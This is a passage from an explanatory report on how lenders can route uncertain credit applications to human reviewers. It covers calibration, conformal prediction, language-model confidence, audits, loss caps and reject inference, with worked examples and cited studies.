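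Suppose the model gives two applicants a default probability of 2 percent each. The first has 12 years of ordinary credit history, and the plausible range for the true probability is 1.5 to 2.5 percent. The second has one credit card, opened last year, and the plausible range is 0.5 to 12 percent. The good reviewer's band in the earlier example began at 3 percent, so a rule that uses only the score approves both applicants. If the rule instead sends anyone whose range extends above 3 percent to human review, the second applicant is reviewed.

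The second rule may not be better. If the reviewer is equally accurate on both applicants, the average gain from a referral depends only on the average default probability, which is 2 percent for both. The lender would lose about $44 on average by giving either applicant a full $40 review.

The range matters because the lender may be able to find out where the applicant falls within it. Suppose that of 100 people like the second applicant, 87 have a true default probability of 0.5 percent and 13 have one of 12 percent, which averages 2 percent. If a $10 check of their bank statements separates the two groups, the lender can approve the 87 and fully review the 13, gaining about $385 per review. The reviews gain about $5,000 in total, and the checks cost $1,000. The same check on the first applicant would waste $10, because a full review isn't worthwhile even if the true default probability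 is 2.5 percent.

Franc and Paplham propose a more formal rule, under which the system abstains when its expected regret exceeds the cost of abstaining. Expected regret is the extra loss the system expects from acting on limited data instead of the true probabilities. If the only choices were to approve or decline, the rule would not refer the second applicant. The lender's cut-off was 13 percent, so it would approve this applicant even if it knew the true probability was 12 percent, and the regret is therefore zero. If the riskier group had a default probability of 30 percent and the average were still 2 percent, the regret would be about $60, and a $40 referral would be worthwhile. Franc and Paplham prove that the rule is optimal in theory but illustrate it only with ten simulated data points.

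### When the probabilities are wrong

To check calibration, a lender groups past loans by predicted default probability and compares each group's prediction with its actual default rate. A plot of the two is called a reliability diagram. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error.

When defaults are rare, this check needs many loans. If 500 borrowers each have a true default probability of 2 percent, between 4 and 16 of them will usually default. If the true probability is 3 percent, about 15 will. So 500 loans may not be enough to show whether a group belongs above or below the band's lower edge.

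A model can rank borrowers well and still estimate their probability of default poorly. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) compared several models by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen good payer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best model had an AUC of 0.80, and two others had about 0.60. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.23, which is worse than their 0.18. The AUCs had wide margins of error, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

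A model that predicted the lender's average default rate for every applicant would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends checking both the calibration error and how widely the predictions spread.

Chow's rule applies one confidence threshold to every decision, so it is less reliable when the model's probabilities are wrong. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) use an example with two overlapping classes. Where the cases are hard to tell apart, the model overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of the other. The first class then needs a higher threshold and the second a lower one, so no single threshold is best for both.

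Suppose a lender's model is accurate for risky applicants but predicts half the true risk for safe ones. To send everyone with a true default probability above 3 percent to human review, the lender must start the review band at a predicted 1.5 percent, while the upper edge can stay at 29.5 percent. The lender should therefore set each edge using the default rates observed near it.

Fumera and colleagues tested separate thresholds on optical and radar images of English farmland, using two models that sorted 5,820 test pixels into five classes. Separate thresholds were more accurate than Chow's rule at the same abstention rate. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the same pixels they tested on, which favors the method with more thresholds to adjust. *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) also found Chow's rule unsuitable when the probability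 estimates are unreliable.

Lenders can also correct the model's probabilities. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve from the model's scores to the observed default rates, and isotonic regression fits a curve that rises in steps. Neither can separate two applicants with the same score. If the lender approved all 100 people like the second applicant, about 2 would default, as the model predicted. A calibration check would show no error, even though the estimate is too high for 87 people and far too low for 13.

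### Thin files and noisy scores

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less informative credit scores are for some applicants than for others. They linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages, income and ethnicity, and tested how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default after a mortgage application. To include people whose applications failed, they looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. This partly avoids the problem of selective labels.

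The score's AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes than for the rest. Blattner and Nelson used a separate model of mortgage lending to estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times the noise in other applicants' scores. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14.

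Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group, then gave the groups equal weight in training, but neither step reduced the gap between groups by much. Differences in the applicants' credit files, such as fewer accounts or past defaults, explained about half of it. This suggests that much of the problem is too little information, which a lender can reduce only by getting more.

The rest of the gap is harder to explain. It was concentrated among people with no past defaults, and adding data on payday loans did not narrow it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that poorer and minority borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make their first default harder to predict. If so, some of the uncertainty that seems to come from thin evidence is really due to chance, and a reviewer could not remove it by collecting more documents.

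When a lender sends uncertain cases to human reviewers, thin-file applicants will tend to make up a large share of the queue, which affects who waits and who gives up. A reviewer who only rereads the file will also have the least information about these applicants.

### Disagreement between models and unfamiliar applicants

A lender can look for thin evidence by training several models on different samples of past loans, or from different random starting points, and comparing their predictions for the same applicant. If five models put one applicant's default risk between 1.8 and 2.2 percent and another's between 0.6 and 9 percent, the lender has good reason to look more closely at the second. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all five models learned from the same lender's files and may share a mistake.

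A lender can also test whether an application is unfamiliar. It might count how many past borrowers had a similar income, job and credit history, or measure how far the application is from the most similar ones in the training data. If the lender uses only loans with known outcomes, applicants who resemble people it has always declined will be unfamiliar by either test.

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) asks when it helps to act automatically on high-confidence cases and set the others aside. Under the theorem, raising the confidence threshold is guaranteed not to lower the accuracy of the remaining decisions if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. For example, if a lender's automatic decisions are wrong 3 percent of the time at medium confidence and 5 percent at high confidence, referring the medium-confidence cases would raise the error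 rate of the remaining automatic decisions.

More usefully, Doku found that this happens because confidence measures based on the amount of data work when the uncertainty comes from missing data, but can fail when the world has changed since the data were collected. Doku tested this on 100,000 film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. The table shows the typical error in the predicted rating after removing the least confident predictions.

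| Test | Confidence measure | None removed | 10% removed | 25% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Number of ratings | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings by date | Number of ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings by date | Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

For new users, removing more of the uncertain predictions kept reducing the error. For later ratings, removing a quarter of the predictions left the error higher than removing none, because a long history is little help in predicting the ratings of someone whose tastes have changed. Disagreement among models was a much better way to identify uncertain predictions for these later ratings. Measuring how recent the data were also helped, but less.

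Resetting the thresholds on newer data did not help, because the measure ranked the cases in the wrong order and a new threshold does not change that order. With 15 percent of predictions removed, the average error was 1.032 with the updated thresholds and 1.028 with the old ones.

Doku also warns against training a second model to predict the first one's big mistakes, since such a model's AUC fell from 0.71 on old data to 0.62 on new data. That advice seems too strong, because in the same paper a similar model that predicted errors did better than the number of ratings, reducing the error on later ratings from 1.027 to 1.016.

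The method also worked on shopping data and on 10,000 hospital cases, but none of the tests involved lending. The evidence that it fails when conditions change comes mainly from the film ratings. Still, a borrower with a thin credit file seems similar to the new film user, and a recession seems similar to the change in taste. A borrower may have 15 years of perfect payments on file, but most of that data is little help if their industry started laying people off last month.

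### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of outcomes that contains the true outcome at a chosen rate. Suppose a lender accepts an error rate of 10 percent and has 999 past loans that it did not use to train the model. Borrowers repaid 950 of these loans and defaulted on 49.

1. For each past loan, the lender takes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened and subtracts it from 1. If the model put a borrower at a 5 percent risk of default, the result is 0.05 if they repaid and 0.95 if they defaulted. A high number means that the outcome was a surprise.
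2. The lender sorts the 999 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.12.
3. For a new applicant, the lender calculates the same number for each possible outcome and keeps every outcome at or below the threshold. It keeps "repay" if the predicted default probability is at most 12 percent, and "default" if it is at least 88 percent.
4. If exactly one outcome remains, the system decides. If both or neither remain, the application goes to a person.

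The resulting set contains the true outcome at least 90 percent of the time on average, even if the model is poor. This guarantee holds only if new applicants come from the same population as the past loans.

In this example, the method meets its target by covering 900 of the 950 good payers, but it covers none of the 49 defaulters if all of them had a predicted probability of default below 88 percent. A future defaulter with a predicted probability of 8 percent gets a set containing only "repay", and the system approves the loan.

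The class-by-class form, called Mondrian conformal prediction, sets a separate threshold for each outcome. The lender takes the 856th of the 950 numbers for the good payers and the 45th of the 49 for the defaulters. If these are 0.10 and 0.97, the lender keeps "repay" as a possible outcome when the predicted default probability is at most 10 percent, and "default" when it is at least 3 percent. Only "repay" remains below 3 percent, and only "default" remains above 10 percent. Between 3 and 10 percent, both remain and the application goes to a person.

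The result is an ordinary referral band with an upper and a lower threshold. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of whether portraits meet the standards for travel documents, also observes that with two outcomes, conformal methods are just threshold rules. Thresholds that the researchers tuned directly did about as well in that study but lacked the conformal methods' guarantee for each class.

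Conformal prediction guarantees that, on average, no more than 10 percent of future defaulters will be automatically approved and no more than 10 percent of good payers will be automatically declined. Limiting the default rate among automatic approvals requires a different method. The lender chooses the 10 percent figure, so it still needs to calculate what mistakes and reviews cost.

If a model separates the classes well, the lender may keep "repay" for predicted default risks up to 8 percent and "default" only from 12 percent. Applications between those thresholds keep neither label and are referred. A slightly lower allowed error rate closes this gap and reduces referrals, but an even lower rate makes the two ranges overlap and increases referrals again.

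In this version of the method, an empty set means only that the predicted probability fell in the gap, so it is not a good way to detect unfamiliar applicants. A very unusual applicant still gets an automatic approval if the model predicts a 1 percent chance of default.

### What the 2026 benchmark found

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested these methods on 15 public datasets from credit, fraud, medicine and engineering, in which one outcome was less common than the other. They did 3,150 runs, using seven types of model, three calibration settings and ten random splits of the data. The target was to cover 90 percent of cases.

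| Method | Average coverage of the rare class | Average share referred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| Class by class | 92.2% | 38.3% |
| Class by class, cost-controlled | 97.7% | 71.9% |

In a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 22.1 percent defaulted. The ordinary method covered 57.7 percent of the defaulters, while the class-by-class method covered 90.3 percent. The gap was much larger in a dataset on truck parts, where only 1.7 percent failed. With the ordinary method, some models covered fewer than 1 percent of those failures. Many loan portfolios have default rates well below 22.1 percent, so the ordinary method may cover a smaller share of their defaulters than it did in Taiwan.

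The results on cost are less convincing. The cost-controlled version refers nearly three-quarters of cases to human reviewers, so the model decides only slightly more than a quarter. Its main cost figures are also based on reviewers who never make mistakes. Singh and colleagues report that the savings disappear once reviewers are wrong about 18 percent of the time, and the good reviewer in the earlier lending example approved 30 percent of defaulters.

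The paper's text and tables also disagree:

- A table gives the cost-controlled method an average cost of 0.021 per case, where a false alarm costs 1 and a missed rare case costs 10. The text gives 0.313 when a review costs 0.5. At that price, referring 71.9 percent of cases would cost about 0.36 in reviews alone. The table therefore probably treats reviews as free, and the 0.313 must come from a lower referral rate.
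- The text gives the cost of a simple cut-off, with no referrals, as 0.510, and so reports a saving of 38.6 percent. The table gives 0.340, which would reduce the saving to about 8 percent.
- The text reports that isotonic regression reduced referrals for one family of models by 6.8 percentage points. The table shows an increase from 26.2 to 41.3 percent.

These errors do not affect the finding on coverage, which follows from how the two methods work. But a lender should not use the savings the paper reports to justify buying such a system.

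A lender would also face problems that the benchmark did not test. Its past loans include only applicants it approved, so the guarantee does not extend to people like those it declined. It also needs enough defaults to set the second threshold, and Singh and colleagues recommend other techniques when there are fewer than 50. The guarantee is an average over all defaulters, so it could hold for 95 percent of those with long credit histories but 70 percent of those with thin files. Separate thresholds for thin files would address this but require even more defaults.

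### How far to trust a language model's stated confidence

Some lenders now use language models to check applicants' documents, where conflicting data would show up. A lender can prompt the model for a confidence score with each answer, and might hope to refer cases with low scores to a human reviewer.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 188 mortgage tasks, such as finding large deposits in a bank statement or checking payroll entries against the employer named on the application. The documents were artificial but based on statistics from real ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8 percent on a measure that gives partial credit. The researchers then had each model rate its confidence in each transaction it listed, from 1 to 5, and dropped the transactions rated below 5. This raised Gemini's score to 83.6 percent and improved the scores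 of five other models, but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

Toles and colleagues suggest that reviewers could use these ratings to decide what to check first, but did not test this. Ratings would help least with mistakes that a model makes consistently. When Gemini got one version of a question wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get a second version wrong as when it got the first right. Four of the models classified deposits from people or companies with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names as possibly foreign in all 120 cases. Running one of these models several times and checking whether its answers differed would not have revealed the problem.

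Other studies give more general reasons for caution about a model's stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' stated confidence was higher than their accuracy on average. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Models gave some wrong answers up to 60 percent confidence when the answers were their own, but close to zero when a user had supplied them. This suggests asking the model to rate its answer as if someone else had given it, though that would not make the ratings reliable.

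*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence remained useful for ranking answers on its test questions. But when the researchers increased the penalty for a wrong answer, the models did not abstain as often as their own confidence implied they should. A lender should therefore collect the model's stated confidence and apply its own referral rule, rather than ask the model to decide when to refer.

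The lender can also recalibrate the number on cases with known answers, as it would with a credit score. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) does this before choosing a threshold for passing cases on. Recalibration cannot help much if the model is equally confident when right and when wrong.

A lender can also use the probabilities the model calculates for each possible next word instead of the model's stated confidence. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, found that a measure based on these probabilities tracked accuracy when models classified financial news. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) applied a similar idea to small-business loans. Its system would accept a language model's decision only if one measure of uncertainty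 was below 0.164 and another was below 47.824. The human assessment behind the system covered only 70 samples and three experts, which is limited support for such precise thresholds.

A model's results on one task may not carry over to another. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested language models on 316 prediction tasks using tables of data, without first training them on examples. Performance varied widely, even between tasks from the same dataset. A lender that has checked a model's confidence on payslips would have to check it again on tax returns.

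## Which losses does referral limit, and which does it leave open?

Referral can reduce losses only on applications that reach a good reviewer, no matter how the lender measures uncertainty. The lender needs other controls, such as caps on loan size and regular audits, to limit losses from wrong decisions that stay in the automatic tier.

### What each routing error costs

The table shows how much routing errors cost the invented lender with 1,000 applications. As before, a default costs the lender $6,000, a good loan earns $900 and a review costs $40. The good reviewer approves 30 percent of defaulters and declines 10 percent of good applicants.

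| Routing error | Applicant | Average cost per case | Cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless referral | Would repay | $130 | 104 | $13,520 |
| Needless referral | Would default | $1,840 | 8 | $14,720 |
| Missed referral | Would default | $6,000 | 12 | $72,000 |
| Missed referral | Would repay | $900 | 160 | $144,000 |

A needless referral usually costs little. When the lender needlessly refers a good payer, it pays $40 and runs a 10 percent risk of losing a $900 profit, plus whatever the delay costs. Needlessly referring a defaulter costs much more, because the reviewer approves 30 percent of these applicants, all of whom the model would have declined. As a result, the 8 defaulters cost more in total than the 104 good payers.

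A wrong automatic decision that is not referred causes its full loss, because nobody gets a chance to correct it. Still, not all of these cases are worth referring. If the good reviewer read all 600 automatic approvals, the lender would avoid about 8 defaults but lose about 59 good customers and pay $24,000 in fees, leaving it about $26,500 worse off. Reviewing the 200 automatic declines would gain it about $49,600. This lender's referral band stops at a default probability of 10 percent, far below the 29.5 percent the formula gives for this reviewer.

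The two kinds of error also differ in how far their costs can grow. A team that reads 150 files a week can make at most 150 mistakes, but the automatic tier has no such limit. If the model's estimates go wrong, 60 of the 600 approved applicants might default instead of 12. The referral rule would not send any more of them to a person, because it relies on the same estimates.

### Do tiers put a bound on losses?

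It is tempting to say that tiers bound the cost of error, because the system approves only low-risk applications without a person. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 automatic loans, each with a default probability below 3 percent. It should expect fewer than 30 defaults and a loss of less than $180,000. But this bound depends on four conditions:

- **The probabilities are right.** If the true default probabilities are five times the estimates, as at the bank in the FDIC's example, the limit is $900,000.
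- **No loan is much larger than the rest.** One default on a $500,000 loan could cost more than all the others together.
- **The number of loans is limited.** The 3 percent threshold limits the expected loss per loan to $180, but the total keeps growing with every loan.
- **Defaults do not come in clusters.** Six years with 18 defaults and one year with 100 also average about 30 a year, but the lender has to survive the bad year.

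Without these conditions, the only certain limit on the credit loss is the amount lent, which is $10 million for 1,000 loans of $10,000. That limit comes from restrictions on how much the automatic tier may lend, not from referral.

### Caps on loan size and volume

An exposure cap can limit the size of each automatic loan, the number of automatic loans per day, or both. The reason for a size cap is that the estimated default probability may be wrong. The referral formula alone does not justify one. At a default probability of 2 percent, the good reviewer is not worth using on a loan of any size, because turning away good customers costs more than the avoided defaults save.

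Suppose the model gives an applicant a default probability of 2 percent, but the true figure might be 10 percent. The table shows what a review would lose or gain in each case, if profits and losses are proportional to the size of the loan.

| Loan | Result of a review if the true figure is 2% | Result of a review if the true figure is 10% | Chance of a wrong estimate that justifies a review |
|---|---|---|---|
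| $10,000 | –$44 | +$299 | 12.9% |
| $50,000 | –$61 | +$1,655 | 3.6% |

A lender should review a larger loan even when it has only slight doubts about the model. It could calculate a threshold for every loan, but a fixed cap on loan size is a simple approximation that still works when the lender has misjudged its uncertainty.

A daily cap limits how fast losses can build up. If the system may approve 400 loans a day, and the lender can lose at most $6,000 on each, it cannot lose more than $2.4 million on one day's loans. Applications above the cap can wait until the next day or go to a person. A cap set a little above normal volume has almost no effect on ordinary days, and it would stop a surge in approvals caused by a fault or a fraud ring, but not a fault that replaced good borrowers with bad ones while the number of approvals stayed the same.

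The Federal Reserve's nonbinding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions limits on use as one possible control when a bank has to use a model before validating it. It gives no amounts for these limits, so each bank has to choose its own.

### What a clean audit shows

Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of 3,000 of the year's 100,000 automatic approvals and finds no processing errors.

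The true error rate may still be above zero. If it were 0.1 percent, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean files would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The chance would be smaller at any higher error rate, so 0.1 percent is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. When an audit finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of files gives approximately this limit.

At the limit of 0.1 percent, 100,000 approvals would include 100 errors. If each error costs $6,000, the total loss is at most about $600,000. This figure is cautious because many borrowers approved by mistake will repay anyway. Auditing 3,000 files at $40 each costs $120,000, and halving the limit to 0.05 percent would take twice as many files.

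The limit also depends on how many errors the auditor notices. If the auditor notices only 80 percent of them, the limit rises to 0.125 percent, or 125 errors and $750,000. A low limit for the whole portfolio also doesn't rule out a much higher error rate in a small group. If 1 percent of approvals go to self-employed applicants, the sample contains about 30 of their files. Even if the auditor finds no errors in those files, the upper limit for that group is nearly 10 percent.

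"Error" in this calculation cannot simply mean "default". Approving an applicant with a 2 percent default probability is a sound decision, but in a sample of 3,000 such loans, about 60 would default, so the measured error rate could never get near 0.1 percent. The lender would also have to wait months or years for the result.

An error here means an approval that the lender's own rules would not have allowed with the correct data. For example, the system might have counted a salary twice or skipped the bankruptcy check. Under this definition, the audit cannot show whether the rules are any good. A lender whose model underestimates every default probability could pass the audit with no errors and still lose money on the loans. To detect that problem, the lender would have to compare predicted and actual default rates.

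### Faults that affect many loans at once

Many processing errors share a cause. Suppose a software update makes the system leave car loans out of applicants' debts. The system approves 400 loans a day, and the fault adds five defaults per hundred loans. After ten days, the lender has made 4,000 loans with 200 extra defaults, which cost $1.2 million. Each further day costs $120,000, so the loss depends on how soon someone notices the fault.

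Repayment records are too slow for this. If the first payment is due after 30 days, the lender will have made 12,000 loans and lost $3.6 million before the first borrower can miss a payment.

Checking 12 files on each of 250 working days, instead of 3,000 in December, would reduce the loss. At least 5 in every 100 approvals must contain the fault, because each extra default comes from a loan that the fault let through. A day's 12 files therefore have a 46 percent chance of including a faulty approval. By the end of the fifth day, the chance is 95 percent and the loss is $600,000. The annual audit would cost the same but might find the fault months later.

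A stop rule can be faster still. It pauses automatic approvals, or sends them all to human reviewers, when a monitored figure leaves its normal range. Suppose the system normally approves 400 of 1,000 applications a day. Chance alone would usually move that number by about 15 in either direction, so a stop set at 450 would rarely cause a false alarm. A fault that added 60 approvals a day would probably trigger it on the first day. Promotions and paydays also change who applies, so the lender would need a wider range or a separate one for each type of day.

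Useful figures for a stop rule are those available the same day, such as the approval rate, the average score, the share of missing fields and the share of applications referred. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model whose results stay outside performance thresholds, but it does not recommend an automatic stop.

Some faults are too small for a stop rule to detect. Because of an error, an underwriting tool at Wells Fargo overestimated attorney's fees for homeowners in foreclosure. Between 2010 and 2018, the bank wrongly refused to change the loan terms or agree a repayment plan in 870 cases, and about 545 of those customers lost their homes (Fortune, 2018). That is about two wrong refusals a week at one of the largest US mortgage lenders. The bank corrected one error in October 2015, but a wider review later found a related error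 that affected accounts until April 2018 (WFAE, 2018).

These were existing loans, but a lender could make the same mistake with new applications. No daily total would have revealed the mistake, but an audit that included refusals and recalculated the fees from the original bills might have. The Federal Reserve's guidance does not count simple arithmetic as a model, so a bank that followed it closely might still leave such a calculation unchecked.

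A fault can also come from outside the lender. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) found that Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, had sent lenders wrong credit scores because of a coding error. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, dates the faulty code to March 2022 and says hundreds of thousands of people had inaccurate scores.

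Human review is a weak defense against wrong scores. A wrong score can move an applicant out of the referral band, and a reviewer who does see the file sees the same wrong score. An auditor who checks the decision against the stored score will also find nothing wrong. To detect wrong scores, the lender could compare this week's scores with last month's, or buy a second bureau's report for a small random sample of applicants.

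### Guarantees for accepted cases

The conformal methods in the previous section limit the share of future defaulters whom the system approves. Selective risk control instead limits the average loss on the cases the system accepts, which is closer to what a lender wants to know about its automatic tier.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) describes a method that first accepts the cases in which the model is most confident, up to a chosen share. It then uses past cases that passed the same test to set a threshold for the model's answers. Suppose a lender allows an error rate of 2 percent and has 999 past loans that passed the test. The method chooses a threshold at which at most 19 of the model's answers on those loans were wrong. Counting the next applicant as a possible 20th error gives 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent.

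As in conformal prediction, this works only if the next applicant could just as well have been one of the 999, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If next month's applicants are riskier than past ones, the past error count doesn't limit future errors.

The acceptance step can break the condition, because the accepted cases are no longer a random selection. Xu and colleagues' exact version avoids this by including each new case when it sets the first threshold, so it must recalculate the thresholds for every case. Another version needs less computation because it sets both thresholds once and adds a safety margin. In tests with a limit of 10 percent, which did not include loans, this second version's average error rate was about 9.6 percent on photographs and 9.3 percent on eye scans.

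The method outputs a set of possible outcomes, and a set that contains both "repay" and "default" can never be wrong. If half the accepted applications got that result, a person would still have to decide them, and all the errors would fall in the other half, where the error rate could be 4 percent instead of 2. The guarantee also doesn't cover the cases that the method refers in the first step.

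*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) avoids the problem of two-outcome sets by deciding directly whether to trust the model on each case. Its method can also handle losses of different sizes, so a lender could set the limit in dollars. The lender can choose a guarantee on either the total loss or the average loss per accepted case.

For example, a lender with 10,000 applications could limit its total expected loss on automatic approvals to $600,000. The system could then approve 200 loans with an average expected loss of $3,000. It could not approve that group if the lender instead limited the average expected loss to $60 per approved loan. The total limit suits a lender with a fixed budget for losses, while the average limit suits one that wants only low-risk loans in the automatic tier.

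A lender could meet either limit by approving almost nothing automatically. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a system can also guarantee to decide a minimum share of cases when the mix of cases has changed. It proves that, in general, no method can reliably guarantee both the limit and the minimum share if it has to work out the change for itself, however much data it has.

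They then tested a method that assumes the change follows a simple pattern and gives no guarantee when the evidence is too weak. In 1,024 simulated settings, a version that was given the exact change produced a guarantee in 583, while a version that had to estimate the change produced one in only 8. None of these guarantees was false. A lender also has to estimate the change, so it may often have to choose between a guarantee on errors and a guarantee on workload.

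### When conditions change

Applicants can change in two ways, and a lender can correct in advance only for a change in their mix. Suppose 80 percent of past borrowers were salaried and defaulted at a rate of 1 percent, while the other 20 percent were freelancers and defaulted at a rate of 5 percent, for an overall rate of 1.8 percent. If freelancers become half of all applicants, the lender can give freelancers' past loans more weight and predict a default rate of 3 percent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser sensors that detect objects, explains that such reweighting restores the guarantee when only the mix of cases has changed.

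If layoffs raise the default rate among salaried borrowers from 1 to 3 percent, reweighting the old loans will not help, because none of them reflect the new rate. This change is more dangerous for a lender than a shift in the mix of applicants, since it can affect many borrowers at once and the affected applicants look the same as before.

In 2023, many lending models had seen little use in bad economic times. According to S&P Global's *Banks, credit unions testing AI models for underwriting in credit cycle*, most companies that sold such models to banks started when the economy was doing well, and their clients were still finding out how the models would perform as credit conditions worsened. Zest AI, one of these companies, had tested its models on scenarios from the 2008 downturn, but VyStar, a Florida credit union that used them, had not yet seen how they performed in practice when arrears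 rose.

A model can also react too strongly to changed conditions. Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers for banks and investors, tightened its lending in the summer of 2025 after some economic indicators briefly worsened. According to the *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9 percent in one quarter to 20.6 percent in the next, although the company saw no material decline in consumers' credit. Its chief executive thought the model was "maybe overreacting" but preferred that to reacting too little. Its chief technology officer attributed part of the change to the model's design and to chance variation in the data.

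American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that Upstart made $2.9 billion of loans in the quarter, while analysts had expected $3.3 billion. If 23.9 percent of applications had become loans, as they had earlier, Upstart would have made roughly 69,000 more loans. Some of those applicants may have been refused, while others may have turned down a higher interest rate. A lender with a stop rule takes the same kind of risk, because a false alarm can lead it to turn away many good applicants in a short time.

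The evidence from the Covid pandemic is harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, compares Italian banks that used AI in credit scoring with those that did not. It uses data from 2019 and 2020 on about 170,000 firms that each borrowed from at least two banks, which makes it possible to compare how different banks treated the same firm. Only 14 of the 117 banks in the sample at the end of 2020 used AI.

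During the pandemic, banks without AI became more generous to longtime borrowers. They increased term lending associated with longer relationships by 1.36 percent and cut interest rates by 0.09 percentage points. Banks with AI did not significantly change their lending or rates. But they had offered these borrowers better terms before the pandemic, and during it the two groups' terms did not differ significantly.

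The study by Gambacorta and colleagues suggests that banks with AI made fewer exceptions for familiar customers in a crisis. That could have meant more false declines, fewer false approvals or some of both. The study does not show that the AI models failed, because the researchers measured how much the banks lent and at what price, not how many loans went bad, and because government guarantees were available for many of the loans.

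### Declined applicants who would have repaid

Because of selective labels, a lender does not normally find out about its false declines. For the same reason, its model learns mainly from the kinds of people the lender already approves.

In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) used an unusual dataset that included a sample of all kinds of applicants, even those the lender would normally have declined, and showed whether they repaid. They trained many versions of a scoring model and ranked them by AUC, first on approved applicants and then on the full sample. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.0132. A lender that chose among these versions by testing them on approved applicants would have done little better than choosing at random.

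The most reliable solution is to approve a random sample of the applicants a lender would otherwise decline. The cost depends on how far these applicants are from the cut-off. If the lender has no reviewers and a single cut-off at a 13 percent default probability, applicants just above it might average 14 percent. Approving them would lose the lender about $66 each on average, so approving 500 would cost about $33,000.

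With the good reviewer, the lender automatically declines applicants whose default probability is 29.5 percent or higher. If it instead approves 500 of them, with an average default probability of 32 percent, it loses about $1,308 per loan, or $654,000 in total. In return, it learns that group's default rate to within about 4 percentage points. Offering loans of $1,000 instead of $10,000 would cut the cost to about $65,000, but people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one.

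A lender could also approve some referred applicants at random, but it should choose them before the review. A decline by the good reviewer raises a default probability of 14 percent to about 53 percent, so approving a random share of the declined applicants would be very expensive. Approving only those the reviewer would approve gives the lender another biased sample.

A cheaper method is to trace declined applicants through a credit bureau and see whether they repaid a similar loan elsewhere. Blattner and Nelson took this approach to failed mortgage applications, using the applicants' other debts. The lender pays for the reports but takes no risk on the loans. However, it learns nothing about people who could not borrow anywhere, and another lender's terms may have been quite different, so someone who defaulted at 30 percent interest might have repaid at 10 percent.

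This bias may be worse if lenders use similar models. Market Business News' *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* describes an October 2026 theory paper by Maryam Farboodi, Péter Kondor and Pablo Kurlat. In their model, when lenders tend to misjudge the same people, more borrowing can shift to lenders that charge high rates. If real markets work like this, applicants whom every ordinary lender wrongly declines will have records only from expensive loans, and those records will make them look riskier than they are.

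Lenders that use neither random approvals nor outside records have to guess. The methods for doing so are known as reject inference.

| Method | How the lender fills the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label all as bad | Treats every declined applicant as a defaulter | Often wrong: four in five of the invented lender's automatic declines would repay |
| Cut-off labels | Labels each applicant good or bad using the current model's estimate | Repeats the model's mistakes |
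| Parceling | Groups applicants by score and randomly labels a share of each group as bad | Needs a good guess at each group's default rate |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble declined applicants | Fails where no approved borrower is similar |
| Self-learning | Labels the applicants on whom the model is most confident, retrains the model and repeats | Early mistakes can spread |

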